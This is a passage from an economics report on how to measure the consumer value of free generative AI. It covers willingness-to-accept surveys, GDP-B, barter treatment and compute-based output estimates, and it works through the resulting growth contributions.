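| US hours-based account | Diaries, domestic workers' wages, stocks of durables | Around 2029 or 2030, if new editions keep coming every three to four years |
| UK output-based account | Miles, meals, laundry loads and care hours, with market prices | Provisional in late 2027 and fuller in late 2028, if ONS keeps its current pace |
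| Output-based account with paperwork | The UK data plus counts, prices and hours for paperwork and planning | No date, as ONS is still reviewing its coverage |
| UN guidance with quarterly diaries | A large, continuous diary survey | Within months, but only where such a survey was already running in 2026 |
| Coyle and Nakamura's time accounts | Diaries with second activities, ratings of each activity, and a survey on the value of time | No date, as it is a proposal |

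BEA promises only periodic updates to the American account, so the dates given for it are inferred from the gaps between past editions on BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* page. The diaries are published sooner, usually by the middle of the following year, so a forecaster could follow the hours without waiting for BEA to value them.

The provisional British figures are also less informative than their dates suggest. ONS based them partly on modelled data, which could easily fail to reflect new patterns if the model relies on earlier ones. The provisional inclusive income figures for 2025 have no breakdown by service.

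Surveys could start asking about value sooner than any of these accounts could begin. Coyle and Nakamura note that economists already ask people how much money they would accept to go without a free digital service such as social media. GDP-B, a proposed measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP growth, relies on such answers.

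## What is AI worth to the people who use it?

American users of generative AI would want about $125 a month, on average, to go without it, but half of them would take $11 or less. The average implies a benefit of more than $170 billion a year, most of which GDP leaves out. The surveys behind these figures offered only hypothetical payments, and about half of the total comes from the one user in eight who turned down $500.

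### Asking people to give up AI for a month

Economists can value a free chatbot by its users' willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment they would take to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used WTA to estimate the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States.

WTA equals consumer surplus because people who give up a product also stop paying for it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $60 to the subscriber, a surplus of $40. Losing the subscription saves them $20, so $40 in compensation would leave them no worse off. For someone on a free plan, the whole value is surplus.

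In March 2026 the economists recruited people through Prolific, a paid survey website, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. They asked the remaining 1,908 people whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month from the next morning in return for a sum of money. Each person answered yes or no to one sum, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

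A single answer reveals little. Someone who turns down $50 has a WTA above $50, but it could be $51 or $5,000. With about 270 people seeing each sum, though, the share who refuse at each level traces out a demand curve. The economists fitted a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices:

Pr(accept p dollars) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

They chose α and β to fit the answers as closely as possible. A larger β means that acceptance rises faster as the offer grows. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

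mean WTA = ∫ from 0 to 500 of [1 − Pr(accept p dollars)] dp

The area gives the mean because a person whose WTA is $30 refuses every offer below $30 and accepts every offer above it, adding $30 to the area.

The median came out at $11.48 a month and the mean at $124.50. Those two figures are enough to recover the fitted curve, on which β is about 0.41:

| Payment for a month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
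|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

On this curve, more than a quarter of users would go a month without AI for a dollar.

### From one month to a national total

To get a yearly total for the country, the economists multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

The number of users comes from applying Bick and colleagues' adoption rate to Americans aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out everyone older. The same calculation for July 2025 is $98 × 98.78 million × 12, or $116.2 billion. On these figures, the total rose 48 per cent in about eight months, as the number of users grew 17 per cent and the mean monthly value per user grew 27 per cent.

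The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the estimate, which was $183 billion in July 2026. Since March, all the growth has come from new users, and the value per user has fallen slightly. If the total uses Bick and colleagues' adoption rate for the second quarter of 2026, 61.8 per cent, there were about 127 million users and the average user valued AI at about $120 a month.

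Axios (2026) put the US economy at $30 trillion in July, so $183 billion equals about 0.6 per cent of GDP. That percentage only gives a sense of scale, because consumer surplus is not part of GDP and converting it into a growth rate takes further steps.

People value some other free services more than AI. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by Collis, puts the value of ten popular digital goods at $1.29 trillion a year in the United States, about seven times the July figure for AI. For single services, Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a median WTA of $37.76 a month for Facebook and $150 a year ($12.50 a month) for Wikipedia. The typical AI user values all AI tools together about as much as the typical Wikipedia user values Wikipedia.

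### How a few dozen answers move the total

The mean is 11 times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. The median better describes a typical user, but the national total has to be calculated from the mean. If nine people value a service at $10 each and a tenth person values it at $1,000, the service is worth $1,090 to them altogether, but multiplying the median by ten would give $100.

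The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, uses the median anyway and gets $16 billion. That is not a valid total, for the reason above, but he is right that the mean is only as reliable as the top of the curve. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. Those respondents account for at least 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the mean, or about half.

About 270 people saw the $500 offer, so 12 per cent is around 33 people. With a sample that small, chance alone could easily have produced 8 or 16 per cent, which would change the $60 to about $40 or $80 and the national total by about $28 billion in either direction. The dip in value per user between March and July is much smaller than this, so it may be due to chance.

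Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the $500 cap makes their estimate too low, because some of the people who refused would want far more than that. The cap does lower the estimate, but the fitted curve overstates how many users refuse $500, at about 18 per cent when only 12 per cent did. A logit curve with the same median that matched the 12 per cent would have a mean of about $100 and give a total of $138 billion. Some people who refuse $500 may also be rejecting the question rather than putting a price on AI.

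The rise since 2025 may be overstated too. Slides by Collis show an earlier demand curve, from a survey with seven offers from $1 to $400. Joining its points with straight lines gives a mean of $98 and a median of a little over $3. The 2026 paper reports the same mean and median for July 2025, so this is probably the same survey, although the slides date it to the end of 2024 and the paper gives $500 as the top offer in both years. If the first survey did stop at $400, a fair comparison would cut off the 2026 curve there as well. The 2026 mean would then be about $106, and the rise since 2025 would be 9 per cent instead of 27.

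The median is a better sign that users value AI more than they did, because a change in the top offer would hardly affect it. The median at least tripled, whether the 2025 figure is the $3.39 in the paper's table or the $2.27 in its text.

### Would people take real money?

Nobody in the Stanford surveys received a payment or lost access to anything. People may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, and economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias.

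Hypothetical valuations can be too low or too high. When Facebook users faced a real chance of being paid to leave, their valuations were 3.5 times as high as the hypothetical ones, according to Collis. If the same held for AI, the Stanford estimate would be far too low. But *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) found the opposite for slower devices. In a survey, the median person wanted $3,723 to accept a permanent 30 per cent loss of speed. Among people who had first tried a slowed device, the median was $823. Users who have never tried a month without AI may also overestimate how much they would miss it.

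The closest thing to a real-money test of AI's value to users is an experiment designed to study loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered American ChatGPT users $40 for each week without AI assistants. They assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device.

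The researchers first screened 7,900 people, and 2,895 of them (37 per cent) were willing to stop for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. On the Stanford curve, roughly 75 per cent of users would accept that sum. It is unclear from the paper whether all 7,900 were asked, and some people may have refused because they didn't want to install the extension or fill in the surveys. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the Stanford survey overstates the payment users would want.

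Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 49 broke the deal by using AI at some point, although they stood to lose an $80 bonus.

Zhao and colleagues also asked how long people worked each day and found no significant difference between the two groups. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out that AI saves time at work. Its margin of error is about 0.16 standard deviations, or nearly 40 minutes a day if daily working time has a standard deviation of around four hours. Workers who use AI report saving only about 25 minutes a day.

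A proper test would make the Stanford question binding, which the economists list as future work. *PRISM-X* (2026) similarly used binding bids to measure what people would pay. Participants chatted with four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random, and anyone who had bid at least what it cost to run got access at that cost. Since the bid didn't affect the price, participants did best by bidding exactly what the subscription was worth to them.

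### Accepting and paying

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. stevenc81 cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell that found an average ratio of about seven to one. Dividing the mean by seven gives about $18 a month, or $25 billion a year. This correction accounts for most of the difference between his estimate and the economists'.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that WTA is the right measure for something people already have. WTA is better for estimating how much worse off people would be if AI disappeared, while what people would pay is a better guide to how much AI companies could charge and is closer to what GDP records. What people would pay also depends on income, since a student on a tight budget can't pay $125 a month however useful the tool is. A ratio averaged over many different goods may not apply to chatbots, so $25 billion is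 only a rough lower figure.

stevenc81 also asks why only about 5.6 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay $20 a month or more if the average user values AI at $124.50. But most people who turn down the subscription keep the free version. Their choice shows that the paid version isn't worth $20 a month more to them than the free one, and says nothing about what they would want for losing both.

### Giving up one tool or all of them

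The value people place on AI in a survey depends heavily on how many tools the question covers. Someone might want $100 to go without any AI for a month but only $2 to go without ChatGPT, because Gemini is free and nearly as good. Respondents used 2.6 different products on average, and those who used more products did not have significantly higher valuations, which suggests that people can easily substitute one tool for another. Adding up separate surveys of each tool would therefore greatly underestimate the total value.

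stevenc81 would halve the estimate because people could fall back on Google Search, Wikipedia and their colleagues. This correction is unnecessary. A respondent who gives up AI tools keeps all of those and can take them into account when answering.

The wording of the question may have made the estimate too low, though. The body of the paper refers to "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix refers to "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot". A respondent who took this to mean just one of them would have accepted a smaller sum. The economists add that people may forget about the AI built into search results and customer service, which would also lower the estimate.

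### Who answers online surveys

People who take surveys on Prolific may be keener on technology than other Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from an outside source. That addresses the number of users but not how often they use AI, which was the strongest predictor of value. After adjusting for other differences, the median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Regular users made up 44 per cent of the sample. If they make up a smaller share of all AI users, the survey's mean value is too high.

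Estimates of paid AI use vary widely. About a quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription, including ones their employers paid for, which is 14 per cent of all adults if 56 per cent use AI. Parks Associates similarly found that 16 per cent of internet households use a paid AI application. But the Bank of America Institute found that only about 3 per cent of households paid for AI in February 2026 (reported in New England Public Media, 2026).

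Prolific users also spend their days differently from the general population. Rinderknecht and Doan (2025) compared time diaries from 156 Prolific users and 136 people on a similar site with diaries from the American Time Use Survey. The online workers did less housework and care work and spent more time at home and alone, even after adjustment for demographic differences. The Prolific survey may therefore be a poor guide to what AI is worth to people who do a lot of housework and care work.

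### Work use and double counting

Nearly half of the respondents (48.6 per cent) use generative AI for their jobs, and the economists asked for one answer covering both work and home. Work use added $9.10 a month to the median. If AI helps an employee produce more and the employer sells the extra output, GDP already includes that gain, so adding the whole $172 billion to GDP would count it twice.

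But GDP includes only part of AI's value at work. A worker might want $200 to give up AI because it makes the job less tedious, even if the employer sells no more than before. Suh and Oh argue that workers can also gain or lose when AI changes which tasks they spend their time on. Workers may benefit little from working faster if AI takes over the tasks they find fulfilling.

Asking about personal use separately would solve most of this. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is a registered trial with 10,000 people in France that includes a question on what they would accept to go a week without using AI for personal reasons. The registry lists no results.

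### When people value something that doesn't make them better off

WTA measures how much people want to keep something, which can differ from how much good it does them. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely and reported using AI less. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. The effect is small, though, and the experiment found no change in general well-being. The control group also had a higher dropout rate (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent), which could bias the comparison.

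Habit could explain part of the difference. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) paid people to temporarily cut their social media use and found that they kept using it less after the payments stopped. They concluded that social media are habit-forming and that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. If AI is similar, some of the $124.50 compensates people for breaking a habit.

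People may also want AI because others have it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education, with real money at stake. Social pressure raised the amount by more than 60 per cent. A parent who would pay $10 if no other teenager had the tool might pay $16 when most of them do. The extra $6 is for keeping up with other teenagers, so if every family spends it, no child gains an advantage. Social media can have the same problem. Students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok, The Hamilton Project reports, yet many use platforms they wish didn't exist.

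By contrast, surveys probably undervalue AI companions. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) surveyed 1,989 Americans about five uses of AI and found the least interest in romance. Respondents rated other people's interest higher than their own, which suggests that embarrassment leads people to understate theirs.

### Valuing the time people spend

An older method infers value from how people spend their time instead of asking them. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow set it out in *Valuing consumer products by the time spent using them* (2006) and applied it to the internet. Browsing costs very little money, but it takes time that people could use for something else, including paid work, so their hourly wage acts as the price of an hour online. High earners spend less time online for personal reasons, and Goolsbee and Klenow used the size of that difference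 to estimate how sensitive people are to this price.

In simplified form, with a straight demand curve, the calculation is:

surplus = w × h ÷ (2ε)

Here w is the value of an hour, h is the number of hours spent, and ε is the percentage by which people cut their hours when the price of an hour rises by 1 per cent. If someone plays a free game for 10 hours a month, values an hour at $19 and has an ε of 1, the surplus is $95 a month. In *The Attention Economy* (2012), Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh applied the same idea to free digital services, which take people's attention instead of their money.

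This is reasonable for a game or a video site, where people come for the time they spend there. It fails for a tool whose purpose is to save time. In the earlier tax example, a household needed six hours to do its return without AI, and valued an hour at $19. The table shows what the time-based method would give if the chatbot kept getting better, with ε at 1:

| Hours on the return with the chatbot | Time-based surplus | Value of the hours saved |
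|---|---|---|
| 4 | $38 | $38 |
| 2 | $19 | $76 |
| 1 | $9.50 | $95 |
| 0 (an AI agent does it all) | $0 | $114 |

As the chatbot improves, the time-based surplus falls towards zero while the household's gain triples. The hours-based account of household work has the same flaw.

The method could also credit AI's benefits to other products. In Blank and colleagues' browsing records, ChatGPT took up only 0.4 per cent of browsing time, so it would seem worth very little. If people spend the time ChatGPT saves them watching films, the time-based surplus of film sites rises instead.

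### Surplus and AI revenue

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. It compares this with about $7 billion of US revenue at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. The $97 billion figure applies the same $98 a month as the 2025 estimate to fewer users. It may be too high for 2024, because a smaller survey that December found a median of only $0.52.

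The 2026 paper compares a surplus of $172 billion with revenue of $14.2 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1. It describes the $14.2 billion as worldwide consumer revenue, but the source it cites is a July 2025 forecast of that year's spending. The surplus for July 2025 is a better match for that forecast and gives a ratio of about 8 to 1. The economists say the gap between surplus and revenue fits William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 3 per cent of the gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century.

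stevenc81 thinks that the gap has nearly closed. He puts US revenue from AI at about $49 billion in 2025 and at an annual rate of $80 billion or more in early 2026, which would make the ratio about 2 to 1. But about $37 billion of the 2025 figure came from businesses, and consumer surplus doesn't include what businesses gain. His 2026 figure also draws on company-wide totals, such as Anthropic's $30 billion a year, which include customers abroad. Consumers alone spent about $12 billion on subscriptions in 2025. The Stanford surplus for that year is about ten times as large, while his own reduced estimate of $20 billion is less than twice as large.

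Revenue per user differs widely between companies. *The Price We Pay* (cassettegroup) cites Counterpoint Research estimates that Anthropic earns $16.20 a month per user, OpenAI $2.20 and Google $1.10. The median American user's $11.48 a month, for all AI tools together, is well above the OpenAI and Google figures. It is below Anthropic's, probably because many people use Claude for work.

Growth in consumer revenue doesn't always mean AI has become more valuable. Suppose a chatbot is worth $30 a month to someone who uses it for free, and the company starts charging $20 a month. If the user pays, GDP rises by $240 a year and the user's surplus falls by the same amount, although the chatbot is no better.

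## Can free AI services be added to a growth figure?

Economists can add free AI services to a growth figure, but they should count only the yearly change in the services' value. The $172 billion that AI was worth to Americans in March 2026 is the whole value of having AI compared with not having it. Adding all of it to one year's GDP would count several years of gains as growth in that year. A rough calculation from the surveys behind that estimate puts AI's contribution at about 0.2 percentage points of growth in the year to July 2026, and other reasonable choices in the calculation make it much smaller.

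### Levels and growth

Suppose an economy produces $10,000 billion a year, and in the second year a free app appears that is worth $100 billion a year to its users. The total including the app rises to $10,100 billion, so growth that year is 1 per cent. In the third year the total is still $10,100 billion, so growth is zero, although people enjoy the app as much as before. Adding the app's full $100 billion to growth every year would wrongly show growth of about 1 per cent in the third year too.

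In *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, Hulten and Nakamura (2021) also warn against adding an estimate of a technology's value to annual GDP without adjusting for the time it covers, because the estimate may cover many years of improvement.

Adding the $172 billion surplus from AI to the level of GDP is also a mistake. GDP values things at their prices, and most things are worth more than that to the people who buy them. In preliminary survey results from *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), electricity and running water at home were among the things Americans valued most. A total that included the surplus from AI but not from running water would measure neither production nor well-being.

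### How GDP-B brings in a new good

*GDP-B* is an attempt to include new and free goods in growth figures consistently (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025, *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*). An earlier manuscript (2023) works through two examples using two methods.

The simpler method adds up "total income", which is GDP plus the money people would need to be equally well off without the free good:

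GDP-B growth = (GDP₁ + m₁ × N₁) ÷ (GDP₀ + m₀ × N₀) ÷ P

Here 0 and 1 are the earlier and later years, m is the yearly payment a typical user would need, N is the number of users and P is the rise in prices.

For Facebook, the economists surveyed 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017. They told participants that one choice in every 200 would be carried out for real, with that person paid to stay off Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Multiplied by 202 million users, that comes to $102 billion in 2017, compared with nothing in 2003, before Facebook existed. Real GDP grew by 28.82 per cent between those years, and GDP-B by 29.50 per cent. The difference of 0.68 percentage points is about 0.05 points a year.

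The second method uses a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy a good. Growth statistics compare the prices and quantities of the same goods in two periods, but a new good has no earlier price. In 1940, the economist John Hicks suggested treating the good as if it had been on sale in the earlier period at its reservation price. Its arrival then counts as a fall in price, and a bigger fall means a bigger gain.

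In the Facebook example, the formula is:

added growth = (R − w) × N ÷ [G × (1 + P)]

- R is the reservation price. The economists estimated it at $2,152 a year in 2003 money, or $2,792 in 2017 money.
- w is what Facebook was worth to the median user in 2017, $506.
- N is 202 million users.
- G is GDP in 2003, converted to 2017 money with consumer prices, or $14.9 trillion.
- P is the rise in GDP prices relative to consumer prices, which is about 1.01.

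The top of the fraction is $462 billion and the bottom $30 trillion, which gives 1.54 points over 14 years, or 0.11 a year.

This result depends heavily on the reservation price, which nobody can observe. The economists also tried a rule of thumb, which gave $780, and an estimate that included the most extreme survey answers, which gave $8,126. Average growth, officially 1.83 per cent a year, rises to 1.84 per cent with the lower price and 2.20 per cent with the higher one. The calculation also uses only the last term of their formula. Another term, for the value of Facebook itself at $506 a user, would add 0.68 percentage points over the period.

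The economists asked 213 students in the Netherlands how much money they would want in exchange for going without their smartphone cameras for a month. One student in 50 entered a lottery that could lead to the researchers sealing the cameras with tape that broke if anyone peeled it off. The median answer was €68. Applying that to 12 million Dutch smartphone users adds 0.21 percentage points a year to growth between 2008 and 2017. The manuscript's abstract and conclusion give 0.63 and 0.62, but its calculation supports 0.21.

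Even the 0.21-point estimate is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the median runs from €34 to €137, which alone would put the contribution between 0.10 and 0.42 points. The calculation also values cameras at zero in 2008, although many people then owned separate digital cameras and got some surplus from them. Only the improvement over those cameras should count as growth.

### A worked example for AI

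The total-income method can be applied to AI because Brynjolfsson and colleagues have repeated their survey. They put the surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. The table uses an assumed GDP of $30 trillion in the second year, with 2 per cent growth from the first year and no change in prices.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP ($ billion) | 29,412 | 30,000 | 2.00% |
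| Surplus from AI ($ billion) | 116 | 183 | 58% |
| GDP plus surplus ($ billion) | 29,528 | 30,183 | 2.22% |

AI adds 0.22 points. Adding all $183 billion to the second year alone would have added more than 0.6.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also split changes in the total into the effects of new users, higher value per user, and an interaction, which is the rise in value per user applied to the new users. If the number of users rose from 98.8 million to 127 million and the average value from $98 to $120 a month, new users would add $33 billion, higher value $26 billion and the interaction $7 billion. Half of AI's contribution that year would then come from its spread to more people, which can't continue indefinitely.

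Several assumptions affect the result:

- **The two surveys are comparable.** If the 2025 survey stopped at offers of $400, cutting off the 2026 one there too would reduce the contribution to about 0.13 points.
- **The mean is the right average.** The Facebook calculation used the median, so that a few extreme answers could not dominate it. With medians, AI's value rose from about $4 billion to $16 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. That adds only 0.04 points over eight months, or 0.06 at a yearly rate.
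- **Nothing else lost value.** If people who use chatbots now care less about search engines, the surplus from search has fallen, and a full GDP-B would subtract the loss.
- **Prices did not change.** With 3 per cent inflation, the contribution would be 0.02 points lower.
- **GDP includes none of the gain.** Any part of the surplus that comes from extra output at work is in GDP already.

All except the inflation adjustment are hard to check. The choice between mean and median matters most. The mean is correct for a total, as the previous section explained, but a change in the mean between two surveys of about 2,000 people can easily be chance. Because this choice matters so much, comparing AI's 0.22 points with Facebook's 0.05 doesn't show that AI matters four times as much.

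### Free services as barter

Another approach measures what free services cost to provide rather than the consumer surplus they generate. In *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) treat these services as barter. A television viewer, for example, watches advertisements and gets programmes in return. They treat a free chatbot as marketing for the paid version, and users of the free chatbot give their attention and personal data in exchange for it.

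In a hypothetical example, an AI company spends $100 million a year running its free chatbot, $60 million of it on household use and $40 million on business use. The barter treatment adds $60 million to household consumption and the same amount to household income, as payment for the users' attention. The business use is an intermediate input, so it cancels out of GDP. GDP rises by $60 million, regardless of how much people value the chatbot.

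The effect on real growth comes mostly from falling prices. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI-created content fell by 41 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If the company in the example again spends $60 million on household use the next year, that money buys what would have cost $102 million at the old prices. Real consumption of the chatbot therefore rises by about 70 per cent.

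On this basis, free content added 0.04 points a year to US growth from 1929 to 1995, 0.09 from 1995 to 2022 and 0.22 from 2022 to 2025. The last figure matches the worked example for AI only by coincidence, because it covers all free content paid for by advertising or marketing, including television, web search and company websites. That content cost $1,489 billion in 2025, before deductions for business use and the costs of selling and distribution. Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably explains the acceleration after 2022, which would make AI's contribution about 0.13 points a year.

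That attribution depends on a weak price index. The economists had no direct measure of the price of AI content, so they assumed that AI software gets cheaper as fast as training datasets grow. The datasets double in size every eight months, which implies that prices fall 65 per cent each year. Averaging that with cloud computing prices, which have been fairly stable, gives almost exactly 41 per cent. Doubling a dataset doesn't halve the cost of producing a chatbot's answers or make them twice as good, so the figure could be far too high or too low. The economists acknowledge that their estimates rely on strong assumptions about prices, and that the split between consumers and businesses affects the results.

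The barter method fits national accounting better than GDP-B does because, like the rest of GDP, it values things at prices or costs. Statisticians already estimate a value for some transactions without money, such as payment in kind. But the barter method measures what companies spend on free services, so if AI companies spent heavily on free plans to win customers from one another, the estimate would rise even if users gained nothing.

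### Getting more from the same goods

In standard growth accounting, innovation lets producers make more from the same labour and capital. Hulten and Nakamura add a second stage, in which consumers turn the goods they buy into well-being. They call innovation that improves this stage "output-saving innovation", and Coyle and Poquiz applied the idea to chatbots that spare people a doctor's appointment.

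Their example is a free app that steers drivers round traffic jams. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year, including $300 on petrol. With the app, it makes the same journeys on $200 of petrol and spends the other $100 on meals out. GDP still records $1,000, but the household now has what used to cost $1,100. Hulten and Nakamura write this as:

expanded GDP = (1 + θ) × GDP

Here θ (theta) is the gain as a share of GDP, 10 per cent in the example. They estimate θ by dividing people's willingness to pay for the improvement by GDP, and conclude that expanded GDP probably grew faster than real GDP over the three decades before they wrote.

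For AI, this approach would use much the same survey evidence as GDP-B. Dividing the $67 billion rise in surplus by GDP of $30 trillion gives a θ of 0.22 per cent for the year to July 2026, so the two methods agree. They also have the same problem when surveys ask about one AI tool at a time. Hulten and Nakamura point out that separate estimates for each technology, holding everything else constant, do not generally sum to the total gain.

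| Treatment | How it values a free service | What the estimate covers | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-B, total income | Payment users would want | Facebook, US, 2003–17 | 0.05 |
| GDP-B, reservation price | Fall from the price at which nobody would buy | Facebook, US, 2003–17 | 0.11 |
| GDP-B, total income | Payment users would want | Smartphone cameras, Netherlands, 2008–17 | 0.21 |
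| GDP-B, worked example | Payment users would want | Generative AI, US, from July 2025 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Barter | Cost of providing it | All free content, US, 2022–25 | 0.22 |

### Why AI output can grow by 2,000 per cent

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) calculate that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by 2,290 per cent in 2024 and 2,271 per cent in 2025, multiplying almost 24-fold each year.

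1. They use data centres' electricity consumption and the types of chip installed to work out how much computing took place, and rental prices for chips to put a value on it. The value rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, or 2.4 times.
2. They assume that half of the computing goes on running AI models for users, known as inference. To find how fast inference gets cheaper, they take models at the same level of performance on benchmark tests and track the lowest price for processing a million tokens. It falls by about 97 per cent a year. Because newer models write longer answers, they reduce this to 94 per cent, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much each year. Multiplying 2.4 by 16 gives growth of nearly 39-fold in inference.
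3. The other half goes on training and research, where better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. Output there grew almost ninefold.

Combining the two halves gives the 24-fold rise. These figures measure how much AI computing can do at a given standard, so they are useful for tracking the industry's capacity. The total includes free use, because it consumes computing too.

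Token counts are a poor measure of benefit because people don't value tokens in proportion to their number. A household that plans its meals with a chatbot doesn't benefit 16 times as much when tokens become 16 times cheaper. Hulten and Nakamura make a similar point about medicine. Several doses of a weak drug may never achieve what one dose of a strong drug does, so treating higher quality as greater quantity can be badly misleading. The surplus that Americans reported from AI rose by 58 per cent in the year to July 2026, and even that may be an overestimate.

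The adjustment also produces totals that make no sense as a measure of income. Korinek and McKelvey define "AI GDP" as the value that AI computing creates, minus inputs such as electricity and labour. In 2025 it was $251 billion at that year's prices, about the revenue of US airlines. At 2023 prices, it was $31.2 trillion, roughly as much as the entire US economy produces, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices.

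The paper describes the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness as uncertain and notes that people use powerful models for simple tasks. It also calculates an upper bound for the effect on GDP. If every quality improvement passed into the goods and services people buy, real growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The true figure is probably far lower, because reaching that bound would require most of the improvement to get to customers without loss.

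### What the new accounting rules change

The 2025 SNA doesn't add the value of free use to household consumption. Apart from listing AI as a type of software, its main change affecting AI is to count data as an asset. Coyle and Poquiz explain that statisticians will value data by adding up production costs, including labour and equipment, plus a mark-up for businesses that sell their output. A company that spends $10 million assembling data for its own long-term use will therefore add to investment and GDP.

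Coyle and Poquiz see two problems with valuing AI-related assets at cost. The value of training data depends on how good the resulting model is, so the same data can become more valuable without anyone spending more on them. And a song or design generated in a few seconds would be valued at almost nothing, although a business might use it for years. Quality is also a problem for AI that people pay for. If a chatbot improves while its subscription stays at $20 a month, measured real output rises only if statisticians manage to adjust the price for the improvement.

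Coyle and Poquiz list three options for free services. Statisticians could count the cost of providing them as household consumption, which is close to the barter treatment. They could run choice experiments like those behind GDP-B. Or they could value free versions at the price of paid ones. By Coyle and Poquiz's figures, OpenAI had 384 million non-paying weekly users in May 2025, so at $20 a month each, the third option would value their use at about $92 billion a year. That is almost certainly too high, because most of those people could have bought the paid version and chose not to.

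Coyle and Poquiz's more immediate proposal is for statistical agencies to collect data on businesses' AI purchases from firms' transactions or administrative records. Official surveys ask whether firms use AI but rarely what they buy or how much they spend, so statisticians can't trace AI from the companies that make it to the industries that use it. Coyle and Poquiz also want Britain and the EU to separate software research from software copies in their investment data. Both changes would show where AI enters production but wouldn't measure what households gain.

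The BEA has not changed how it calculates US GDP to account for AI. The barter estimates are in a BEA working paper, and the views in it are the authors' own. New Space Economy summarises three other BEA working papers on AI. In the first, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Economy* (2025), Tina Highfill, David Wasshausen and Gregory Prunchak explain that AI already contributes to GDP through software, research, chips and data services, but is not listed separately. They outline a satellite account that would estimate AI's share of each category by regrouping production that GDP already includes.

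The other two papers, by Highfill and Jon Samuels, compare industries that use a lot of AI with those that use less. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, was about 2 points a year higher in the AI-intensive group after 2021. The result is weaker when they classify industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. Their *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026) finds that prices rose more slowly in the AI-intensive group, by about 2.3 points. Neither paper shows that AI caused these differences, and both cover only what businesses produce for sale or for their own use, so a household that does its tax return with a free chatbot would not appear in them.

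## How large could the unmeasured gains be?

If AI doubled the productivity of all unpaid household work, the gain would be worth about 16 per cent of extended GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 1.5 per cent a year, which is large by recent standards but far from explosive growth. Better leisure could be worth more, and no similar calculation limits its value. After American productivity growth slowed in 2004, economists tested whether unmeasured gains from free technology explained the slowdown and found that they were too small.

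### Doubling the productivity of household work

BEA estimates that households produce 16 per cent of extended GDP. Suppose AI lets people get twice as much done at home with the same hours and equipment. If extended GDP starts at 100 and market output stays at 84, household output rises from 16 to 32 and the total rises to 116. Over ten years, that is growth of about 1.5 per cent a year. After that, the extra growth stops unless household productivity keeps rising.

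This estimate is generous because it assumes that a second dinner is worth as much as the first. Most people would rather have the same dinners for less effort. In that case AI saves half the hours and equipment, which is worth 8 per cent of extended GDP, or 0.8 per cent a year over ten years.

Explosive growth of 30 per cent a year would make an economy nearly 14 times as large after ten years. If market output stood still, household output would have to rise 81-fold over the decade for extended GDP to grow that fast.

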